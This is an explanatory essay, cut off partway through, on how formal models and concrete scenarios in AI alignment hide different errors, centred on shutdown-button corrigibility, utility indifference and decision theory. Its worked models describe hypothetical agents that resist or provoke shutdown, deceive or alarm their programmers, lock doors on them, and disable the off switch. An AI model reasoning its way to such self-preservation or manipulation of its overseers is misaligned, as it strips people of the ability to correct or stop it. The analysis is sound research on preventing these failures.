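# Formal notation and concrete scenarios in arguments about AI alignment: which errors each reveals and hides

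## What are the two styles of argument, and what counts as an error in each?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it concerns machines more capable than any that exist. Nobody can yet run the experiments that would settle questions about such machines, so a lot depends on the quality of the arguments. Researchers tend to argue in one of two styles. Some set up a small mathematical model, with letters for an agent, its actions and its goals, and derive a result. Others describe, step by step, what a particular machine does in a particular place. Each style can hide mistakes that would be obvious in the other.

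A well-known example concerns a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The claim is that it will resist shutdown, even though nobody gave it any wish to survive. In symbols, let *p* be the probability that someone presses the robot's off switch before the coffee arrives, and let U be a number for how much each outcome is worth to the robot. The robot can leave the switch live or disable it:

EU(leave live) = (1 − *p*) × U(coffee) + *p* × U(no coffee)

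EU(disable) = U(coffee)

EU stands for expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Disabling has the higher expected utility, by *p* × (U(coffee) − U(no coffee)). This difference is positive whenever there is some chance of a shutdown and coffee has more utility than no coffee under the robot's goal.

A concrete scenario can make the same claim. A robot in an office kitchen earns 1 point for delivering a cup and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that someone in the corridor will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points. If it cuts the wire to the switch first, delivery is certain and it can expect 1 point, so it cuts the wire.

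The example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) includes his short version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2019 Russell put a harsher version to Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, in which the robot has a button that switches off the human. The public thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell called the result "a simple mathematical observation", but LeCun was not persuaded. Whether he should have been depends on what kind of error one is looking for.

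### Agents, utilities and choices

An *agent* is anything a modeller treats as making choices, such as a person, a robot or a company. Its *policy* is its complete rule for acting, a function from what it observes to what it does. For instance, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who can switch off a robot. Her policy takes the value of the robot's plan to her and returns the probability that she lets the plan go ahead. For a perfectly rational human, that probability is 1 if the value is zero or more and 0 if it is negative.

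A *utility function* gives each outcome a number that represents how much the agent prefers it. The office robot's utility function assigns 1 to coffee and 0 to no coffee. *Expected utility* is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is where the 0.9 came from. *Argmax* means the option for which some quantity is largest. The *maximum* of 0.9 and 1 is 1, and the argmax is the action with that expected utility, "disable the switch".

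The probabilities in the average can change with the action, and people who forget this reach silly conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He has overlooked that studying raises his chance of passing.

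The apparent fix is to use the probability of passing *given* that he studies, but "given" has two readings. If a coin with an unknown bias lands heads, you should raise your estimate that it will land heads next time, even though the first toss does not affect the second. An action can likewise be evidence for something it does not cause. A *decision theory* is a rule for making choices based on beliefs and preferences, and the two standard ones differ on which reading to use. Evidential decision theory rates an action by what one should expect on learning that the agent took it, while causal decision theory rates it only by what it would cause.

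### Newcomb's problem

For the student, the two rules give the same answer, since studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they give different answers, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time studied you and guessed which you would do. She put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone. She has since left, so the contents of the boxes are already fixed when you choose.

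| | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory treats your choice as news about the prediction. If you learn that you took one box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full; if you learn that you took both, it is 1% likely to be full. Treating dollars as utilities:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

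Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So you should take one box, and the margin is enormous.

Under the causal rule, your choice cannot alter what is already in the box, so your probability *q* that the box is full is the same whatever you choose. Taking one box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. If *q* is a half, that is $500,000 against $501,000. If *q* is a hundredth, it is $10,000 against $11,000. Taking both boxes is always worth exactly $1,000 more, however accurate the predictor is.

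Neither calculation contains a mistake. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box tend to leave rich. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone who left with the million could have had another $1,000. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, blames fifty-seven years of deadlock on philosophers failing to view the problem in concrete terms. For example, the predictor doesn't need to be uncannily accurate. With these payoffs, the evidential rule favours one box once her accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which a statistician with good records on past participants might manage.

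Neal, himself a statistician, describes such predictors in detail and argues that anyone facing one should take both boxes. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor, however, would have to simulate your thoughts, so you could not tell whether you were the person or the simulation. If you might be the simulation, your choice can affect what goes in the box, and even the causal rule recommends taking one box. An evidential theorist can reject Neal's conclusion about the statistical predictor, because the evidential calculation still favors one box there. But on either view, the simulation case shows that specifying how the prediction works can reverse the causal rule's recommendation without changing the rule.

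The difference between the two rules has a standard notation. *Conditioning* on an event means supposing that you learn of it, while *intervening* means supposing that someone sets it from outside, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with an operator called *do*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, which defends a third rule, illustrate the difference with a woman who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If you learn that she took the $1, she probably had a reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. If you instead force her hand towards the $1, you have no new grounds for believing in the strange man, and she just ends up poorer.

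Pearl's operator changes the action and whatever lies causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else alone. In Newcomb's problem, P(full | one box) is 0.99, while P(full | do(one box)) is simply *q*. With V for the utility of the outcome and E for its expected value, the two theories come to this:

Evidential: argmax over actions *a* of E(V | *a*)

Causal: argmax over actions *a* of E(V | do(*a*))

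On paper they differ by a two-letter operator. In the boxes they differ over whether to leave $1,000 on the table.

A second problem helps to test the evidential rule, which might look like the obvious winner if we considered only Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares show that renaming parts of their model of an evidential agent's beliefs in Newcomb's problem turns it into a model of this one. The evidential agent therefore gives up smoking, although this does not protect her from cancer, and the causal agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the intuition that the best agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem and would smoke in this one. If you share this intuition, your judgement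 depends on something that the renamed model leaves out. They think the missing element is the difference between a predictor, who models the agent's reasoning, and a lesion, which does not. They also concede that the lesion problem is "badly confused", because it requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires.

### Formal, concrete and vague

The pair of equations about the coffee robot is a *toy formalism*, a small mathematical model in which the author represents agents, actions and goals as symbols and gets results by calculation or proof. The office kitchen is a *worked scenario*, a specific case that the author follows step by step, with named things in place of variables. A scenario may also contain numbers. We get from the equations to the kitchen by *instantiation*, replacing each variable with a particular thing or number (here *p* becomes 0.1, and the two utilities become 1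 and 0).

Much writing about AI uses neither formal notation nor concrete scenarios. An article in Scientific American introduces the coffee robot with the general claim that a machine with a specific purpose also has "a wish to preserve its own existence". LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, in the opinion piece that set off the 2019 thread, claimed that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination "any more than horns do". Both claims are *vague abstraction*, general prose without definitions or cases. They seem to contradict each other, but it is hard to tell whether they do, because "purpose" and "drive" are undefined. It is unclear, for example, whether a thermostat would have either. A reader can agree or disagree with these claims but cannot check them. The article does go on to describe the robot and its off switch, which gives the reader a specific case to check.

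Vague abstraction differs from mathematics, and precision differs from concreteness, but people often confuse both pairs. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had to correct the second confusion in an online exchange about his own work. He explained that by "concrete" he means something closer to being able to discuss many examples of a difficulty, show why each one defeats a particular approach, and say where the problem would appear, so that not finding it there would change one's mind. This is different from being "formalized", since an argument can meet that standard without equations and a theorem about all possible agents can fail to meet it.

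The two styles also differ in what they can show. A single scenario can refute a claim about every robot but cannot establish one, because another robot may differ in some way that matters. A derivation that leaves *p* as a variable covers every value of *p*, but only in cases that the symbols describe accurately.

### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is an *invalid step*, a line that does not follow from the lines before it. In symbols this is often a slip in algebra or arithmetic. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares give the evidential value of taking one box as $999,000, but a 0.99 chance of $1,000,000 is worth $990,000, the figure they give two pages later for a different agent. The slip does not affect the conclusion, since both figures exceed $11,000, the value of taking both boxes. In a scenario, an invalid step is an event that nothing earlier in the story explains.

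A *false premise* is a stated claim that is wrong. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks he was mistaken and that many people would still take one. In an evidential calculation, taking one box at that accuracy is worth $600,000 and taking both is worth $401,000, so anyone who calculates that way has a reason to take one. But no calculation can settle what people would actually do, so one would have to ask them.

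A *hidden assumption*, a premise that the conclusion needs but the argument does not state, is harder to spot. The student who talked himself out of studying reasoned invalidly, but he could repair his argument by adding the premise that studying makes no difference to whether he passes. *Towards a Proof-Theoretic Analysis of Incorrect/Incomplete Proofs* (2026) calls such a repair the "weakest precondition", the minimal assumption that makes a faulty inference valid. (The definition excludes contradictions, because anything follows from them.) The same gap can therefore be described as an invalid step or a hidden assumption, depending largely on whether the author would accept the missing premise on seeing it written down. The student presumably would not, whereas a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's boxes uses the same pattern of reasoning and readily accepts the premise that the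 choice makes no difference to what is in the box.

Stories hide assumptions just as well as formal notation does. The philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger set Newcomb's problem in a game show, with an oracle who is right 99% of the time. A working parent takes only the opaque box and wins the million, while philosophy students in the audience scoff. One of those students then plays, after the oracle has asked her only whether she studied philosophy. She takes both boxes and goes home with $1,000. Neal noticed a flaw in this apparent joke about two-boxers. The student knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes and that the oracle had no other information about her, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so she should take both under the evidential rule too.

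The game show lacks a condition that the standard calculation requires and that authors often leave implicit. As Neal states it, the probability that the prediction is correct, given your choice *and everything else you know*, must still equal the predictor's accuracy. "Everything else" includes where you live, what you thought of your decision theory course and whether you have a headache. The story is vivid and easy to follow, but without this condition it describes a different problem from the one its authors intended.

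The last kind of error is a false *bridge premise*. A bridge premise is the claim that a model's symbols correspond to things in the world, so that the model's result applies there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are unusually open about theirs. They intend their game between one human and one robot to "stand in for" situations with many humans, many machines, deception and physical coercion. They write that they believe the core insights generalise, but this belief is not part of their theorem. Often a bridge premise consists only of a choice of labels. *Fetch The Coffee!*, an online reply to the 2019 thread, asks why anyone would label an action in a toy model "fetch the coffee", when the English words make readers picture a machine that understands them. A worked scenario needs a similar premise, that its one robot resembles the robots people will build.

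Of the four errors, a proof can completely rule out only the invalid step. If a computer has checked every line, the conclusion follows from the premises and definitions in the file. Checking also exposes some hidden assumptions, because the checker rejects a derivation that needs an unstated premise. It does not expose an assumption inside a definition, where a reader may miss it, and it does not detect false premises or false bridge premises.

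*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives an example of a correct proof used to support an incorrect claim. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Suppose an AI system asked to settle the theorem wrongly allows zero. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the system can produce a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. Every step would be sound, but the proof would refute a different statement from Fermat's.

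The opposite failure is a statement too weak to matter. In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026), which turned five published arguments into machine-checkable form, some bounds passed the checker but "said almost nothing", which only a human reader could notice. *ProofStudio* (2026) applies two terms from software engineering to proofs. *Verification* means establishing that a statement follows from its assumptions, and *validation* means checking whether the statement captures what anyone wanted. The same paper cites a recent project in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove that code in 123 open-source libraries cannot crash, under explicit assumptions about how the code runs and for inputs up to a set size.

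Proposals to prove things about AI systems themselves have the same limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a safety guarantee as a guarantee that the system meets a written specification, relative to a model of the world around it. If the world model omits the corridor, the proof doesn't cover the person standing in it.

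## How can a formula hide a decision theory?

The coffee robot cuts its wire because it scores 1 point for coffee and nothing for shutting down. The obvious remedy is to give it just enough points for shutting down that it has no preference either way. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) worked out a careful version of this remedy and found that their agent would build a small arm to press its own off switch whenever a coin landed tails. The algebra is sound, but one definition is at fault because its vertical bar, the symbol for conditioning, brings in evidential reasoning that nobody had set out to use.

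Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite its incentives to resist. They use the shutdown button as a simple model of correction and did not expect anyone to attach one to a real agent.

### A button and two goals

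The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, *a₁*. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, *o*, which includes whether they pressed it. Finally, the agent takes a second action, *a₂*. *Press* is the set of observations in which the programmers pressed the button, and *p(o ; a₁)* is the probability of observing *o* after taking *a₁*. The agent chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function U(*a₁*, *o*, *a₂*).

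The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N, which describes normal operation, is their first attempt at writing down what they want. It may be wrong, so they want a shutdown button. U_S rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two into a single U under which the agent shuts down after a press but has no incentive to prevent or cause one. Any machines the agent builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

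The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Whether it works depends on how many points a shutdown earns. Suppose that behaving normally earns 10 points if nobody presses, and that the programmers press half the time. The agent can deceive them, which lowers the 10 points to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. If a shutdown earns nothing, the expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for behaving normally and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for deception, so the agent deceives them.

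Now suppose a shutdown earns 20. Behaving normally is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. If the agent can give up 1 point of its normal reward to alarm the programmers, so that they press 90% of the time, alarming them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so it does. Soares and colleagues prove the general versions in their first two theorems. The agent will give up some reward to prevent a press if the reward for shutdown is low enough, and to cause one if it is high enough.

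With these numbers, the agent uses neither trick if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If each trick loses the agent only 0.1 points, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. No fixed reward will always work, because the range also moves when the agent's expectations change. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, it expects far more from normal operation, so a reward that used to leave it indifferent is now too low, and it has a reason to guard the button.

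### The correction term

Armstrong had already suggested a way round this. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would simply try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues adapted it by adding a correction term, *f*, which adjusts the reward for shutdown automatically:

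U = U_N(*a₁*, *o*, *a₂*) if *o* is not in Press

U = U_S(*a₁*, *o*, *a₂*) + *f*(*a₁*) if *o* is in Press

*f*(*a₁*) = E[U_N | O not in Press ; *a₁*] − E[U_S | O in Press ; *a₁*]

The capital O stands for the observation before the agent has made it. An agent that has to shut down receives the score it would have expected from normal operation, minus the score it expects for shutting down. It therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button.

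The correction does not depend on *a₂*, so it cannot affect which final action is best. After a press, the agent takes the action that maximises U_S, which is to shut down (Theorem 3).

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Write *v_N*(*a₁*) for E[U_N | O not in Press ; *a₁*], the value of normal operation given that nobody presses. The theorem states that if *v_N* is higher for one action than for another, the agent prefers that action. The proof takes three steps:

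1. If nobody presses, the agent expects *v_N*(*a₁*), by definition.
2. If somebody presses, it expects E[U_S | O in Press ; *a₁*] + *f*(*a₁*). The two U_S terms cancel, which again leaves *v_N*(*a₁*).
3. It expects the same amount in both cases, so E[U ; *a₁*] = *v_N*(*a₁*), however likely a press is.

The agent now gains nothing by deceiving or alarming the programmers. Theorem 5 shows that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button. That sounds like what the programmers wanted.

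### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues then tried the formula on a case where the agent's observation also includes the result of a fair coin toss. Heads is worth 10 under U_N and tails is worth nothing. The agent can watch the coin or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

Watching: *v_N* = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Building the arm: *v_N* = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

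With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so heads is certain given an unpressed button. Theorem 4 implies that the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

The same reasoning favours wild gambles, which might matter more than a silly habit with coins. Take a bet with a 1% chance of 100 points and a 99% chance of nothing. If the agent can arrange for a press whenever it loses, it scores the bet at 100 and prefers it to a certain 50. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing damage after any bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

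### Where the evidential reasoning enters

Soares and colleagues write that this behaviour "seems reminiscent" of what evidential decision theory prescribes, and they quote the philosopher David Lewis, who had criticised that theory for "an irrational policy of managing the news". But an agent following causal decision theory would build the arm too, so the behaviour does not show that their agent follows evidential decision theory.

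The punctuation helps to explain why. The semicolon in E[U ; *a₁*] only marks which action the probabilities go with, so a causal theorist can read *a₁* as do(*a₁*) without changing the results. The vertical bar inside *f* means conditioning, so that part of the formula concerns what to expect on *learning* that nobody pressed the button.

Suppose a strict causal decision theorist has this utility function, and that a shutdown in itself is worth 0. If she builds the arm and the coin lands heads, she gets 10. If it lands tails, the arm presses the button and she gets a correction of 10. Building the arm causes her to score 10 either way, so she builds it. The designers asked an evidential question when they calculated the correction and wrote the answer into the payoffs, so changing the agent's rule for choosing between actions cannot remove it.

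Sick pay can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a saleswoman makes $1,000 on good days and nothing on bad ones. Half her days are good, and she can tell at breakfast which kind of day it will be. Her employer sets her sick pay at her average earnings on the days she works. If she calls in sick on every bad day, she works only good days, so her average and her sick pay are both $1,000. She can work this out without any unusual theory of rational choice.

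The mistake is easy to miss in Theorem 5 because "believes that nobody will press the button" has the same two readings as "given" in the last section. If you know about the arm and learn that nobody pressed the button, you can infer that the coin landed heads, but if someone holds the button up by force, you can infer nothing about the coin. The proof establishes the theorem under the first reading, while a reader who pictures a robot calmly working probably has the second in mind.

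The correction also assumes that, after any first action, there is some chance that nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues don't state this assumption. If an arm pressed the button on both heads and tails, a press would be certain. Calculating E[U_N | O not in Press] would then require dividing by zero, so the comparison in Theorem 4 would be undefined.

### Repairing the formula with do()

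Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem and left the details for later. A reader soon proposed online that the agent, after a press, should receive the most that U_N would have allowed *given the observation it actually made*, and a second reader generalised the idea. One co-author welcomed the result and rewrote it with Pearl's operator, so that the bonus after a press became E[U_N | do(O not in Press)]. He thought it seemed to meet all the requirements but warned that it probably had undesirable properties somewhere.

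In a later comment he spelled out how to calculate this bonus. He split the observation into *p*, the state of the button, and *r*, everything else. He then set *p* to "not pressed" from outside and averaged over *r* using the agent's beliefs *before* it made the observation. In the coin case, the average under those earlier beliefs is 5, so if the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent gets 5 instead of nothing. The arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and watching is still worth 5, so the agent still builds the arm.

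The first reader's version avoids this problem because it uses the coin's actual result. The table lists the three rules beside their sick-pay equivalents. It assumes a shutdown is worth 0 in itself, and watching the coin scores 5 throughout.

| Bonus after a press | Equivalent sick pay | Payoff on tails with the arm | Value of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of U_N on learning that nobody pressed | Average on days worked | 10 | 10 |
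| Average of U_N if someone sets the button to "not pressed", coin unknown | Average if she had worked every day | 5 | 7.5 |
| U_N with the coin as it actually fell | What she would have made that day | 0 | 5 |

So conditioning accounts for only half of the arm's advantage. The other half comes from swapping a known bad result for an average one. Koen Holtman, a computing scientist who has written several papers on corrigibility, blames the 2015 failure on using a conditional probability where the calculation needed "a Pearl counterfactual". "Counterfactual" is the right word because, in Pearl's terminology, a counterfactual starts from what actually happened (the coin landed tails) and changes one thing, whereas a plain intervention does not take the coin's result into account. A formula that uses *do* must therefore also specify what stays fixed.

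### An offer in two wordings

Another objection to the do() version soon came up in the same discussion, and a participant credited it to Benja Fallenstein, the paper's second author. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and normal operation is worth 0 unless the agent accepts a deal. A stranger asks for 1 point now and promises 2 points later if some condition holds. The agent's answer depends on how the stranger words the condition.

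"Press" could refer to two things. One is a hand pushing the button, which the agent can see and which therefore belongs to *r*. The other is *p*, a flag inside the machine that records the push. In the hypothetical the agent considers, the do() operator switches off the flag but does not change the hand's push.

If the stranger promises 2 points *if nobody pushes the button*, the agent imagines the flag off. Somebody still pushes the button in this imagined world, so the agent gets no reward there and the deal is worth −1. The agent declines. If the stranger promises 2 points *if the flag is off*, the agent imagines the flag off and the reward arriving, so the deal seems to be worth −1 + 2 = 1, and the agent accepts. In reality somebody pushes the button and the flag goes on, so the agent would lose a point and get nothing back from either deal.

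The author who had written the do() version conceded that his agent cares about an imaginary world in which people push the button and the flag stays off, so anyone can exploit the agent by promising rewards in that world. The obvious patch, which he called "horribly hacky", is to make the agent believe that nobody can act on the state of the flag.

"O not in Press" seemed clear enough while people were only manipulating the formula. The stranger's offer showed that Press could mean either an event in the room or an entry in the machine's records. The ambiguity was in what the last section called the bridge premise, and it took a specific case to reveal it.

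### Two slips

Both the paper and the discussion contain a small error of the kind that a change of style tends to expose. Soares and colleagues give heads a value of 10 and tails a value of 0, but then refer to an arm that presses the button in "the unlucky case that the coin comes up heads", when the unlucky case is tails. No calculation depends on the sentence, and anyone still picturing the coin can correct it.

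The other slip is in the long do() formula. Its first line should apply when *p* is "not pressed", but the printed condition is "if r = not Press", and *r* is by definition everything except the button. Read literally, the condition never holds, so the second line always applies, and the agent maximises U_S in its final action and shuts down whether or not anyone has pressed the button. The discussion continued as if the letter were *p*. An earlier formula in the same discussion has its two branches swapped, so that the agent works normally after a press and shuts down otherwise.

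The wrong letter is arguably harder to notice than the harmless slip about the coin, even though it changes everything the agent does, because a reader who knows what the formula is for will mentally correct it. Working through a single case would expose the error. If the coin lands heads and nobody touches the button, the agent switches itself off.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

Indifference has a drawback even with the arm gone. In Theorem 6, the agent chooses between two first actions. One is slightly better under U_N, and the other is much better under U_S if somebody presses the button. The agent always picks the one that is better under U_N, no matter how small its advantage or how large the other action's advantage under U_S.

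Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop when someone presses the button would cost 0.01 points under U_N, and that machines which fail to stop would cost 1,000,000 points under U_S. The agent saves the 0.01. It knows that if somebody presses, the correction term will grow to cover the entire loss:

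Obedient machines: U_S = 0, *f* = 10, total 10

Disobedient machines: U_S = −1,000,000, *f* = 1,000,010.01, total 10.01

An indifferent agent could prevent a shutdown without trying to, and without building a new machine. One reader imagined programmers who press the shutdown button with a remote-controlled robotic arm. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips might take the arm apart for its metal, leaving the programmers unable to press the button.

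Soares and colleagues considered this harder to fix than the coin problem, because the compensation is the point of the method. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and accept bad gambles. The second reader in the online discussion instead proposed an agent that chooses its first action as if the probability of shutdown were fixed, say at 10%, whatever the real probability is. This agent has a reason to spend 0.01 points on obedient machines, because 10% of 1,000,000 is much more than 0.01. It still has no reason to influence the button, because nothing it does to the button changes the 10%.

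The same reader saw a weakness in his proposal. The more an agent thinks is at stake under U_N, the less the fixed 10% restrains it. An AI convinced that it must take over the world to save it might build an army of assistants and decide that giving them off switches was not worth the risk of failure. He hoped that a well-designed U_S would penalise large failures enough to prevent this, which shifts much of the difficulty to designing U_S.

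### Have later methods solved it?

Armstrong and others later developed several kinds of indifference. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out when an agent that learns its values will try to manipulate the learning, and describes an indifferent agent that does not. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* looks for a way to compensate the agent separately at different levels of utility.

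Causal versions fail in their own way, by ignoring warnings. Suppose a coin toss determines whether somebody will press a button. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which is worth 1 if the button is pressed, or a staple, which is worth 1 if it isn't. A sensible agent would use the coin to choose and score 1 every time. An agent that considers only a button set from outside learns nothing about the button from the coin, so it has no reason to prefer either object and can expect 0.5. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* says a method that avoids causal counterfactuals would be desirable, but leaves open whether one exists.

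A scenario in *Stop button towards a causal solution* shows where this could lead. The AI locks every door that leads to its shutdown button and tells the people outside that they want to press it "for causes". It cares only about wishes that arise by outside intervention, as if by an act of God, and theirs arose because the AI alarmed them. This absurd speech is a fair reading of a formula in which *do* cuts the wish off from its ordinary causes. Any actual wish to shut down a machine will have such causes, the most important being the machine's behaviour.

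The dispute resumed in 2025 with *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reproduces MIRI's case from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI says it held workshops on the button problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody had a really good idea. According to MIRI, one clever fix is equivalent to an AI that thinks a button press is impossible. Such an AI would terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback, because it would then believe that setbacks are impossible too.

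One commenter replied that he had found a good idea within minutes, then learned that it resembled Armstrong's indifference with a known tweak. In his view, it "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching between two goals without giving the AI an incentive to control the switch. In his example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses it when he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the delay.

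This story passes the test that the 2015 formula failed. The compensation depends on where Bob is and what the traffic is like *when Alice presses the button*. If he has just lost half an hour in a traffic jam, pressing the button won't bring it back, so he has no reason to scare her into pressing it. MIRI's argument about the terrified user applies to the original conditional formula but not to this story.

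The commenter also acknowledged that Bob would not spend one extra minute on a route that passes near both places in case Alice presses the button, because he will lose nothing if she does. This is the same result as Theorem 6, with a minute's walk in place of the building-site software. MIRI's statement of the problem explicitly requires the AI to install the same button on any robots it builds, so Bob solves the narrow problem but not all of MIRI's.

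Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what counts as a solution. Holtman considers the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved, and lists several designs with proofs, including some of his own. He also points out that Soares and colleagues proved only that one approach fails, although they are often cited as having proved the problem impossible. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, has since proved more general theorems about the difficulty. Holtman concedes that one can always invent an environment that defeats a given design, and that whether corrigibility is solved depends on which kind one means. The coin and London examples suggest that the incentive to press or protect the button can be removed in small models. The two sides do not yet agree on a way to make an agent *look after* its button without sacrificing too much or trusting U_S too much.

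### Which decision theory do trained systems follow?

Everything so far assumes that a designer writes down a utility function and a rule for choosing. Developers instead train current AI systems without explicitly giving them a decision theory, and some proposals depend on which decision theory a system acquires. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025) proposes a way to construct goals under which a system accepts later updates. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter who favoured this kind of work thought that causal decision theory was the likely default for AI systems and that the empirical evidence supported this.

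Theory gives that view some support. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell and colleagues studied systems that learn by trial and error how much reward each action tends to bring. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one where each action it takes is the best available given that it follows that policy. In some environments, the learner may never settle.

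Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the learner's policy but cannot foresee its occasional random experiments. A learner that almost always takes one box usually gets $1 million. When an experiment makes it take both boxes, it gets an extra $1,000, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor notices and stops filling the opaque box, and the learner ends up taking both boxes for $1,000 each time, as a causal decision theorist would.

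But suppose the predictor can also foresee the experiments, with 99% accuracy. Trials in which the learner takes one box then earn far more on average than trials in which it takes both, so the same learner comes to prefer one box. The training method is the same in both cases, so whether the result looks causal or evidential depends on what the predictor can foresee.

In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld and colleagues asked language models from several companies both questions whose answers all decision theorists would accept and questions on which they disagree. The models' answers to the disputed questions varied a good deal, but models that did better on the uncontroversial ones tended to favour evidential decision theory. This is weak evidence against treating causal decision theory as a safe default, because the models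 are two years old and a model may recommend one thing when asked about boxes but do another when it has something to gain.

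## What else do symbols for agents take for granted?

The corrigibility formula was meant to make an agent indifferent to its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled an agent that is unsure what people want and so has a reason to let them decide. They proved that such an agent never gains by disabling the switch. The proof is correct, but it relies on assumptions about the agent, the human and what each knows, and most of these are hard to see in the notation.

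### Why the robot waits

In the Off-Switch Game, a robot has a plan that is worth U to a human, Alice. The robot tries to get as much value for Alice as it can, but it doesn't know U. It can go ahead without asking, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait, leaving the switch in working order. Alice knows U and is perfectly rational, so she lets the plan proceed if U is zero or more and switches the robot off otherwise. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), which is U when U is positive and 0 otherwise.

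Acting: E[U]

Switching off: 0

Waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of either alternative. If the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

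The coffee robot cut its wire because its model of people was different. In its model, shutdown was a 10% risk unrelated to whether anyone wanted coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their result no longer holds if the human is replaced by a chance event of this kind, like lightning. If lightning switches the robot off half the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the robot goes ahead without waiting.

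### When Alice makes mistakes

Now let Alice err with probability *e*, so that she sometimes stops a good plan and sometimes approves a bad one:

Waiting: 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

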